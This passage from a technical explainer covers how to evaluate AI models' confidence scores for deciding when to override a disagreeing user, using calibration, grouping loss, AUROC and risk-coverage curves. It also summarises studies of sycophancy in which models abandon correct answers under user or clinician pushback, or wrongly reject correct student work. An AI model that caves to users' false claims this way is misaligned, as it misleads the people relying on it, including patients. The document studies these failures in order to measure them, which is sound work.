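| Internal | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Behavioural | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The behavioural signal had the worst ECE, but it had twice the resolution of the verbal signal and the best Brier score. The internal signal looked as well calibrated as the verbal one with 10 bins, but clearly worse with 15.

The verbal signal had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy, which was only 28% on these questions. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and question set, and in nine of these the calibrated verbal signal never rose above 0.5. An assistant that used it with a threshold of 2/3 would never override the user in those nine, however low the signal's ECE.

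The study covers one family of models, all small by 2026 standards, and the matched questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations. The probe was trained to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, so a probe trained on correctness might do better. Some of the resolution probably comes from distinguishing easy question sets from hard ones, which is less useful to a developer whose assistant handles only one kind of question. The study also didn't include users disputing the answers. Still, Ghosh and colleagues have a second reason for caution about stated confidence, because the results barely correlated with one another when they asked for it in three formats.

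### What cases with the same score can hide

Resolution measures how far a score separates cases, but not how much better another score could do. *Grouping loss* measures this as the variance of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same score. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Six in ten of them have it, but the group could include some people who are certain to have cancer and others whose risk is 20%.

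In the running example, score A gives 0.6 to cases where the assistant's true chance of being right is 0.9 or 0.3. Both are 0.3 away from 0.6, so the grouping loss is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the resolution that B has and A lacks. The Brier score can also be split into reliability, grouping loss and a remainder that no use of the available information can remove. The sum is 0 + 0.09 + 0.15 for A and 0 + 0 + 0.15 for B.

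*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that *recalibration*, which relabels the values of a score, can reduce the reliability part but can't directly reduce grouping loss. The developer needs other information, such as the topic, to separate cases with the same score.

B's grouping loss is zero only if nothing besides the topic affects whether the assistant is right. Once the developer also knows which users are specialists, B's score of 0.9 on topic X covers 50 cases where the assistant has a 40% chance of being right and 450 where it has about a 96% chance. The grouping loss is then 0.028 on topic X and 0.014 over all 1,000 cases. The loss rises, although the score is unchanged, because the developer now has information that the score doesn't use.

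A reliability diagram can't show any of this. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The model is calibrated whether it has learned that the coin is fair or can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because each case has only one outcome, and its true probability can't be observed. The 2022 method groups cases with similar scores into bins, splits each bin by other features and compares accuracy between the parts. It also corrects for differences in score within a bin, which would otherwise inflate the estimate. The method can't detect differences within a part, so its estimate is a lower bound. For example, a developer who split the disagreements by the user's language could find no difference in accuracy and miss the one between topics.

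Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found such a split in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used agreement among its repeated answers as its confidence. The overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. When they divided the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet they estimated the grouping loss at only about 0.002. Because this average can be small even when errors are serious for some groups, there is reason to check *multicalibration* as well.

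### The loss that recalibration can't remove

Grouping loss matters to an override rule only if it leads to worse decisions. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) measure the harm to decisions in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* as *regret*, the utility lost compared with a rule that knows the true probability in every case. They divide it into calibration regret, which the developer would recover by recalibrating the score, and grouping regret, which would remain after recalibration.

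If the true probabilities are 0.9 on X and 0.3 on Y, and a wrong override again loses 2 points, B's total of +350 is the best possible.

| Score | Points | Calibration regret | Grouping regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +350 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| B rescaled (0.99 and 0.8) | −200 | 550 | 0 |
| Constant 0.8 | −200 | 200 | 350 |

The last two scores make the assistant override the user every time, so both total −200. Recalibration turns the rescaled B back into B, which restores B's total. It turns the constant 0.8 into A, so the assistant always defers and the total rises only to 0.

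Calibration regret arises only where recalibration would change the decision. In each such case, it equals (G + L) × |c − t|, where c is the accuracy at the case's score and G, L and t are the gain, loss and threshold as before. For the rescaled B on topic Y, the regret is 3 × |0.3 − 2/3| = 1.1 points in each of 500 cases.

ECE is therefore a poor guide to the value of recalibration. Scores of 0.99 on X and 0.6 on Y have an ECE of 0.195, but at a threshold of 2/3 they already lead to the right decision on both topics. The constant score of 0.8 has almost the same ECE, 0.2, but loses 200 points through miscalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same weakness in tests with six language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. Their estimate of calibration regret accounted for 88% of the variation in how much recalibration helped, while ECE and similar measures had very little relation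 to the improvement.

Grouping regret has no exact formula in terms of grouping loss, because it depends on where the true probabilities lie as well as on how widely they spread. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead prove a lower bound per case. If V is the grouping loss at a given score, the regret is at least

(G + L) × (V − V_min)

or zero if this is negative. V_min is the largest variance that can occur without causing any regret. It equals c(t − c) when c is below the threshold and (1 − c)(c − t) when c is above it.

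For score A, c is 0.6 and t is 2/3, so V_min is 0.6 × 0.0667 = 0.04. The variance would equal V_min if the assistant had a 2/3 chance of being right in nine cases out of ten and no chance in the tenth. Deferring would then lose nothing, because overriding and deferring are equally good at the threshold. A's grouping loss of 0.09 exceeds V_min by 0.05, so the regret is at least 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 points per case.

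The actual regret is 0.35, or 350 points over 1,000 cases. It is more than twice the bound because the bound assumes the least harmful arrangement of true probabilities with that mean and variance. In the example, half the cases are at 0.9, where deferring gives up 0.7 points each time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove an upper bound,

½(G + L) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

which gives 0.36 for score A. In practice the upper bound is less dependable, because a developer has only a low estimate of V to put into it. If V is too low, the lower bound is still valid, but the true regret may exceed the calculated upper bound.

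The specialists on topic X are a less extreme case. With c at 0.9 and V at 0.028, the bounds on regret are about 0.013 and 0.080 points per case, or about 7 and 40 points over the 500 cases. The actual regret is 40 points, which is how much the assistant would gain by deferring to the specialists.

Grouping loss does no harm when every true probability lies on the same side of the threshold as the reported one. Suppose a score of 0.9 covers equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.8 and 1. At a threshold of 2/3, the assistant should override in all of them, so telling them apart would gain nothing. If a wrong override loses 9 points instead of 2, the threshold rises to 0.9. Overriding then loses a point on average when the true probability is 0.8 and gains one when it is 1, so a rule that treats all the cases alike scores half a point less per case than one that overrides only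 when the true probability is 1. At exactly this threshold V_min is zero, so any grouping loss lowers the average score.

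## Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A developer who can't measure grouping loss directly can still check whether the assistant's right answers tend to have higher confidence scores than its wrong ones. This requires only the data from the calibration test, which records each answer's score and whether the answer was right.

### Counting pairs

Suppose the assistant overrides the user whenever its confidence score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes it override in more of the cases where it is right, but also in more of those where it is wrong. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible cut-off, the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do.

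With score B and a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.9, the assistant overrides the user only on topic X. That covers 450 of its 600 right answers (75%) and 50 of its 400 wrong ones (12.5%). With a higher cut-off both percentages are 0%, and with a lower one both are 100%. Score B's curve joins these three points with straight lines. Score A has only the two end points, so its curve is the diagonal.

*AUROC* is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The thousand disagreements contain 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs, and under score B they divide as follows:

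| Right answer on | Wrong answer on | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 157,500 | Right answer |
| X | X | 22,500 | Tie |
| Y | Y | 52,500 | Tie |
| Y | X | 7,500 | Wrong answer |

B's AUROC is (157,500 + ½ × 75,000) / 240,000 = 0.8125. Under score A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for no separation. The swapped version of B has an AUROC of 0.1875. Unlike resolution, AUROC distinguishes a score from its reverse, because it falls below 0.5 when wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones.

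The override decision depends on how likely the assistant is to be right, which can be calculated from the slope of the ROC curve and the assistant's overall accuracy. B's first stretch rises 0.75 over a width of 0.125, a slope of 6, because a score of 0.9 is six times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The assistant is right in 600 cases and wrong in 400, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of being right. The second stretch has a slope of 2/7, which gives odds of 3 to 7, or 30%. This calculation recovers the calibrated values whatever numbers the score originally used.

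### A badly calibrated score with the same ranking

*Score C*, the rescaled version of B, gives 0.99 on topic X and 0.8 on topic Y. Its ECE is 0.295, but rescaling keeps every pair in the same order, so its AUROC is still 0.8125. At the threshold of 2/3, the assistant always overrides and loses 200 points. If the developer moves the threshold anywhere between 0.8 and 0.99, the assistant overrides only on topic X and its total returns to +350.

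In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but many of the scores still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROCs ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and more accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (correlation 0.83). Calibration error was not significantly related to accuracy.

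Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain, giving a point for each right answer and taking away one or two for each wrong one. They set the confidence cut-off using just 20 marked answers, and the models still scored substantially better than when they always answered. These models are old now, and picking a letter is simpler than writing an answer, but the experiment shows that a developer can sometimes make a score like C useful with very little data.

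### Separating topics without separating answers

B's AUROC comes entirely from the difference between the topics. B gives every answer in topic X a score of 0.9, so all the pairs within that topic are ties and the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC within topic Y is 0.5 for the same reason. An assistant that handled only topic X would gain nothing from B, even though the pooled AUROC of 0.8125 looks good.

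A pooled AUROC can also understate how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones within each topic. For example, a score might give 0.5 to right answers and 0.1 to wrong ones on topic X, and 0.9 to right answers and 0.6 to wrong ones on topic Y. The separation is perfect within each topic, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.34 because the 450 right answers on X rank below the 350 wrong ones on Y. The best single cut-off earns 150 points, because it lets the assistant override the user only in the 150 cases on Y where the assistant is right. A separate cut-off for each topic earns the full 600.

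*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) reports both patterns in small models that choose commands in the video game Doom. A rule-based program supplied the right answers to 600 test questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, pooled | AUROC within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Laya's confidence was high for fights and doors, which it usually got right, and low for exits and items, which it usually got wrong. Within each category, its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer couldn't simply set a different confidence cut-off for each category, because the categories were based on the correct command, which a working system wouldn't know in advance.

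Even so, Laya's confidence was the most useful of the three. Bailo passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model. Laya's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.75, 0.15 higher than when a random 30% were passed on, while the other two did no better than with a random selection. Across nine models, each tested with two orderings of the options, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with pooled AUROC. Coarse separation was enough because Laya's accuracy ranged from 0% on exits to 98% on fights.

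The size of Laya's gain is less certain. It shrank to 0.13 when Bailo selected the model and the deferral rate on some games and tested them on others. With the answer options in random order, Laya's AUROC fell to 0.72 and its gain to 0.07. An override rule applies when the assistant and user disagree, and the user's objection changes the ranking if it shifts some scores more than others. A developer should therefore measure AUROC on disagreements, pooled across topics and within each topic the assistant will handle.

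Small samples make these comparisons unreliable. With 1,000 disagreements like those in the example, the measured AUROC of score B would usually be within about 0.02 of the true value, but with 100 it could easily be off by 0.07. Bailo's pilot, on 130 questions, put Strands Decider at 0.41, apparently worse than chance, and ranked two versions of Laya in the opposite order from the larger test.

### Equal AUROCs, unequal payoffs

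AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including ones that no developer would use. It gives equal weight to the part of the curve where the assistant overrides the user in 90% of the cases it gets wrong and the part where it does so in 5%.

Another score also has two values, and its higher value covers 525 of the 600 right answers and 100 of the 400 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.8125, the same as B's. If a wrong override loses 1 point, this score earns 425 points and B earns 400. If the loss is 2 points, this score earns 325 and B earns 350. At a loss of 5 points, this score earns only 25 and B earns 200. The two scores rank answers equally well on average, but B leads to fewer wrong overrides at its useful cut-off, which matters more as the penalty grows.

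When scores have few distinct values, many pairs are ties, including almost a third of B's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that the right answer's score is strictly higher than the wrong answer's. Taken literally, that formula gives ties no credit, which lowers B's AUROC to 0.66 and A's to 0. Ties usually get half credit, but a developer who compares figures from two programs should check that both follow this convention.

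Ties are common in practice. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence as it classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. No cut-off can distinguish between those answers, even if the AUROC looks acceptable because ties get half credit.

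### Risk at each level of coverage

A *risk–coverage curve* shows developers the risk at each level of coverage when a confidence score decides which overrides to make. Coverage is the share of disagreements in which the assistant overrides the user, taking the highest scores first. Risk is the share of those overrides that are wrong.

With score B, the assistant can have 50% coverage at 10% risk or 100% coverage at 40% risk. Score C has the same curve because it ranks the cases in the same order. With score A, the assistant can only have 100% coverage at 40% risk, and picking a random half of the cases would leave the risk at 40%.

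Unlike AUROC, the curve takes the assistant's overall accuracy into account, so a developer can turn any point on it into a payoff:

points = N × coverage × [G − (G + L) × risk]

Here N is the number of disagreements, and G and L are the gain and loss as before. With G = 1 and L = 2, score B yields 1,000 × 0.5 × (1 − 3 × 0.1) = 350 points at half coverage and 1,000 × (1 − 3 × 0.4) = −200 points at full coverage.

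The formula gives zero when risk is 1/3, but a developer deciding whether to raise coverage should compare that threshold with the risk among the added cases, not the average risk across all overrides. On topic Y, the risk among added cases is 70%, well above 1/3 from the start. Starting from topic X, the assistant could add about 318 randomly chosen cases from topic Y before a third of all its overrides were wrong, and by then it would have lost all 350 points.

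The curve also shows the gaps between usable cut-offs. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B reached 97.9% accuracy when they rejected the least confident 23.6% of its answers. To reach 98%, they had to reject 39.7%, because there was no confidence value between those two cut-offs. They then replaced each stated confidence value with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by the digits' token probabilities. This raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and they could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers.

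Drawing a sloping line across such a gap gives the score credit for results that no cut-off can achieve. In the same study, agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five methods by the area under sloping lines, but last by the area under steps. Steps are the better guide for an override rule unless the developer is willing to let the assistant choose at random among cases with equal scores.

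### How much current scores can separate

The model that Yona and colleagues simulated, which lost 52% of its right answers when they cut its errors from 25% to 5%, had an AUROC of 0.71. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss would be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The AUROCs they collected from earlier studies of factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

The researchers simulated 25,000 answers, three quarters of them right. They drew the confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one weighted towards 1 for right answers and the other towards 0 for wrong ones, then relabelled the scores so that calibration was nearly perfect.

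The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Of every 100 questions, the model still answers about 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Reducing that share to 5% with the same two distributions would require a cut-off of about 0.985 on the original scale, and only 2.7% of right answers lie above it. An override rule with a strict limit on risk could therefore end up almost never overriding, even with a score of ordinary quality.

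These figures depend on the shape of the distributions as well as on the AUROC. Score B, with an AUROC of 0.81, removes seven eighths of the wrong overrides and loses a quarter of the right ones. The simulated score has a higher AUROC of 0.85, yet it loses 28% of right answers when it removes four fifths of the errors. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors and right answers, because a single AUROC can hide a large loss of right answers at the error rate a developer needs.

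Scores for long chains of reasoning appear to be weaker. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 answers with written reasoning from six open-weight models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions covered medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The researchers trained more than ten kinds of confidence estimator on ten datasets and tested them on six others, leaving the reasoning models unchanged. Five of the results were:

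| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on individual reasoning steps | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Graph network over the steps | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Classifier reading the full text | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Same classifier, with the step structure added | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The text classifiers, which use only the model's written output, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than estimators that use the model's internal activations. More complicated designs did not reliably improve the results.

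The evidence for a trade-off between discrimination and calibration is thin. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent one because no estimator was best at both. But the last two rows differ by only 0.002 in AUROC, while results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between reasoning models, and stated confidence did poorly on both measures. The more important result is that even the best AUROC was low. At 0.67, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a right one in about a third of pairs.

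The figures are low partly because the researchers calculated AUROC within each dataset and then averaged the results, so the scores don't reflect how well an estimator tells easy datasets from hard ones. The estimators were also tested on unfamiliar datasets, and a small language model graded the open-ended answers, which adds some noise. The study left out agreement among repeated answers because generating so much reasoning several times would have taken too much computation. A developer with a stronger model and graded examples of disagreements with the assistant's own users may get better results, but would need to test this.

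### Reading published hallucination rates

Hallucination rates for the newest commercial models are easier to find than AUROCs. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions that models may decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

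This is roughly the horizontal position of a point on a ROC curve, which is the share of its wrong answers that the model gives rather than withholds. A model can reduce this share to zero by declining every question. Calculating the vertical position, the share of its right answers that the model gives, requires the withheld answers, which the test doesn't collect. Accuracy is the nearest substitute, though it also depends on how much the model knows.

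Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Carbon and 46 for Fable. From these figures one can work out the rest, per 100 questions and rounded:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Points if wrong loses 1 | Points if wrong loses 2 |
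|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 | 49 |

Fable gives nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. The table doesn't show that Carbon's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than Fable's, because it has only one result for each model, and that result depends on how readily the model answers. If a developer could obtain a confidence score for Fable and make it decline more often, it might match or beat Carbon's results.

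Newer models also need to be judged on both accuracy and hallucination rate, since a model that declined every question would get full marks for avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%, but only Claude Fable 5.2 beats it on accuracy. The firm's overall index uses both measures, with accuracy making up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

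A fall in the rate is better evidence when accuracy holds steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra may be better at recognising what it doesn't know. Or it may know more and decline more often across the board, with the extra right answers making up for those it withholds. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would have to make both models answer every question and compare each model's confidence on its right and wrong answers.

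### Whether calibration is the better guide in deployment

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is less useful than calibration for a system in use. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could inflate all its confidences and keep the same AUROC. A calibrated score can be read as a probability and compared directly with a threshold. They want developers to report calibration alongside accuracy on every benchmark. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

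Scores A and C put this view to the test, since A is perfectly calibrated and C ranks better.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Points at threshold 2/3 | Points at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8125 | +350 | +350 |
| C | 0.295 | 0.8125 | −200 | +350 |

On the first day of use, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are right. A developer who compares each score with 2/3 does better with A than with C, even though C has the higher AUROC. This is because the assistant always defers with A, while with C it contradicts 350 users who are right about topic Y.

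The order reverses once the developer knows a few outcomes. With ten marked disagreements from each topic, there is about a 2% chance that either topic's measured accuracy falls on the wrong side of 2/3. The developer can then move C's cut-off and get 350 points, but no cut-off improves A, which needs new information or further training. Real scores have more values than C, so they need more marked cases, but no number of marked cases would let a cut-off improve A.

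Calibration still has some advantages after that. The penalty for a wrong override may vary from case to case, for example between trivia and drug doses. A calibrated score can be used immediately with each new threshold, whereas a single corrected cut-off fits only one penalty. Calibration also matters if the assistant shows its confidence to the user. With score C, it would say it is 80% sure on topic Y, where it is right 30% of the time.

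However, the example Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use to introduce calibration also depends on discrimination. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence indicates which answers are wrong. A model that always reported a confidence of 0.9 would be calibrated, but its confidence would not identify its errors.

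## Testing the assistant on cases where it and the user disagree

Developers usually measure calibration and AUROC on sets of questions where no user has disagreed with the assistant. Good results on these sets don't establish how an override rule will perform, because the assistant tends to be right less often in disagreements than on questions in general. These sets also can't show what the assistant does when a user objects.

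A model that can solve a problem may still agree with a user who insists that correct work is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars used in bridges and roofs. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems, and each found at least 90% of the errors planted in a simulated student's work. The student then handed in correct work and insisted that it was wrong. Even on problems they had solved, the models rejected the correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. A model's accuracy only partly predicted how often it did this.

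The student also told the models that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key had all got a different result. That would be good evidence if it were true, so the models had some reason for doubt. The researchers never asked in a neutral tone about correct work, so it is unclear how many of the rejections came from the student's insistence.

### Building a two-sided test

If the user is wrong in every test case, an assistant that never changes its answer gets full marks. A two-sided test also includes cases where the assistant starts wrong and the user is right. To build one, the developer first asks the assistant each question and grades the answer. A scripted user then disagrees, proposing a wrong answer if the assistant was right and the correct answer if it was wrong.

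Whether the assistant's first answer is right or wrong, some of the user's objections should be bare assertions and others should come with evidence. Suppose the assistant is asked for the capital of Australia. If it answers Canberra, the user says the capital is Sydney, sometimes adding that Sydney is the country's largest city. If it answers Sydney, the user says the capital is Canberra, sometimes adding that parliament sits there. When the user gives no evidence, the assistant can use only its own knowledge and the fact that the user disagrees. Evidence also lets it check whether the user's answer is supported. The evidence for wrong answers needs to be plausible, because otherwise an assistant could pass by accepting every plausible argument.

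Models sometimes change their answers even when the user doesn't object, so the developer also needs a control to tell how many changes the objection caused. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation without the objection but kept everything else the same, including the request to answer again. On harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in this control.

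The wording of the objection can change which model looks best. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only mildly disputed the answer. Across ten models, the two kinds of objection produced almost unrelated rankings. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for an opposite opinion and 22 for a mild dispute. The questions were moral judgements, so the changes weren't necessarily errors. But a developer who tests only one kind of objection could choose the wrong model for users who make the other kind.

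A prompt's framing can also affect how often a model goes along with false statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model did so 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one. Test conversations should therefore resemble the ones the assistant will have.

A test case can combine a user's unsupported claim with evidence for a different answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses cases in which the model's first answer, the user's claim and a supplied passage all differ, so the final answer shows which of the three the model followed. However, the study used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the conflicting passages were deliberately false. The test therefore measures whether a model follows a supplied text, and a developer still needs separate cases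 in which the assistant corrects a real mistake.

### Telling stubbornness from discernment

A two-sided test measures two rates. The *cave rate* is the share of initially correct answers that the assistant abandons when challenged, and the *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. Together they give a point on an ROC curve, with the cave rate on the horizontal axis and the correction rate on the vertical axis. Both rates are low for a stubborn assistant and high for a compliant one. A discerning assistant has a much higher correction rate than cave rate.

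This is the ROC curve for overriding, except that it counts the answers the assistant gives up instead of those it keeps. With score B and a threshold of 2/3, the assistant defers on topic Y and so gives up 150 of its 600 right answers and 350 of its 400 wrong ones. Its cave rate is 25% and its correction rate is 87.5%, a gap of 62.5 points. With score A it always defers, so both rates are 100% and the gap is zero.

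Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, plotted ten models in this way, using multiple-choice questions on which the user suggested a right or wrong option without giving evidence. The models are old or small, but they cover most of the possible patterns:

| Model | Cave rate | Correction rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
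| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

SmolLM3 accepted every suggestion, whether correct or wrong, so it would look ideal in a test that offered only correct ones. GPT-4o mini kept only 38% of its right answers through all three kinds of pressure in the study (suggestions, expressions of doubt and appeals to authority), although it seems resistant to changing its answers when tested on suggestions alone. Because it rarely followed a wrong suggestion, it must have abandoned most of those right answers in response to doubt or appeals to authority.

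Which model is better depends on how often the assistant starts out right, as well as on the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku have similar gaps, but Gemini rarely changes its answer and Haiku often does. If the assistant starts out right in 600 of 1,000 disagreements, Gemini's rates would give about 808 right answers and Haiku's about 714. If it starts out right in only 300, Haiku's rates would give about 856 and Gemini's about 699, slightly fewer than always deferring to the user.

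Correcting a wrong answer is harder when the user disputes it without naming another, because the model must find the right answer itself. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Part of that difference comes from the task, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

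One way a model can tell whether to change its answer is to redo the calculation. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems with two possible answers. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Under most kinds of objection, 70% to 91% of Sonnet's replies showed a new calculation, compared with 15% in the control, and most of these recalculations ended on the correct answer. Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's giving in to the user.

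### Doctors arguing with 21 model variants

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different reasoning settings, 21 variants in all, on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for a different one. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the model changed to the correct one after the clinician argued for it. The cave rate is the share of initially correct diagnoses that the model changed to a plausible wrong one after the clinician argued for it.

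| Model variant | Correction rate | Cave rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and it halved the gap between how often the model was misled and how often it was corrected. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the model is right when a clinician objects. Suppose giving up a right answer does as much harm as keeping a wrong one. If the model is right in about 60% of disagreements, as the assistant is in the running example, the variants with and without reasoning each add about seven right answers per 100 disagreements. The reasoning variant is better only if the model is right more often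 than that.

Newer models have replaced all five variants, so the figures are useful mainly as examples of how models can differ. Factors other than discernment also affect the gaps. The two rates come from different cases, because a model can correct only a wrong diagnosis and abandon only a right one. Arguments for the true diagnosis also usually fit the patient's record better than arguments for a false one. A model could therefore show a gap by judging only how well an argument fits the record, without considering its own first answer.

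Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5, run without reasoning, gave way to the clinician in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted the diagnosis. For Sonnet, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may examine stated reasons more critically and treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though the experiment can't confirm this. In 20 of the 21 variants, a plausible wrong diagnosis did more damage than a poor one.

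GPT-4o was the most discerning of the ten models in Nee and colleagues' test but one of the most compliant here. The studies may have used different versions of it, but their questions and objections differed more. A model that does well when a user makes a short suggestion about a multiple-choice question won't necessarily do well against a reasoned medical argument, or the reverse. Developers should therefore test with the kinds of objections their own users make.

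### Whether resistance to users means resistance to evidence

Newer models also differ widely in how readily they adopt a user's answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often each model adopted an answer from the user, and how often it adopted one from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Opus 5 followed the user in 21% of cases and the reliable source in 27%. Sonnet 5 followed the user in 78% and the reliable source in 98%. Models that followed the user less often also tended to follow the reliable source less often.

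On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct. On the other half, the suggested answer was wrong. Each figure is therefore an average of the correction rate and the cave rate, and a perfectly discerning model would score 50%. Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the reliable source's correct answers, and only if it rejected all the wrong ones. Sonnet 5 followed at least 56% of the user's wrong suggestions, even if it accepted all the correct ones. Neither model was close to perfect, but the averages don't show which had the wider gap between its correction rate and its cave rate.

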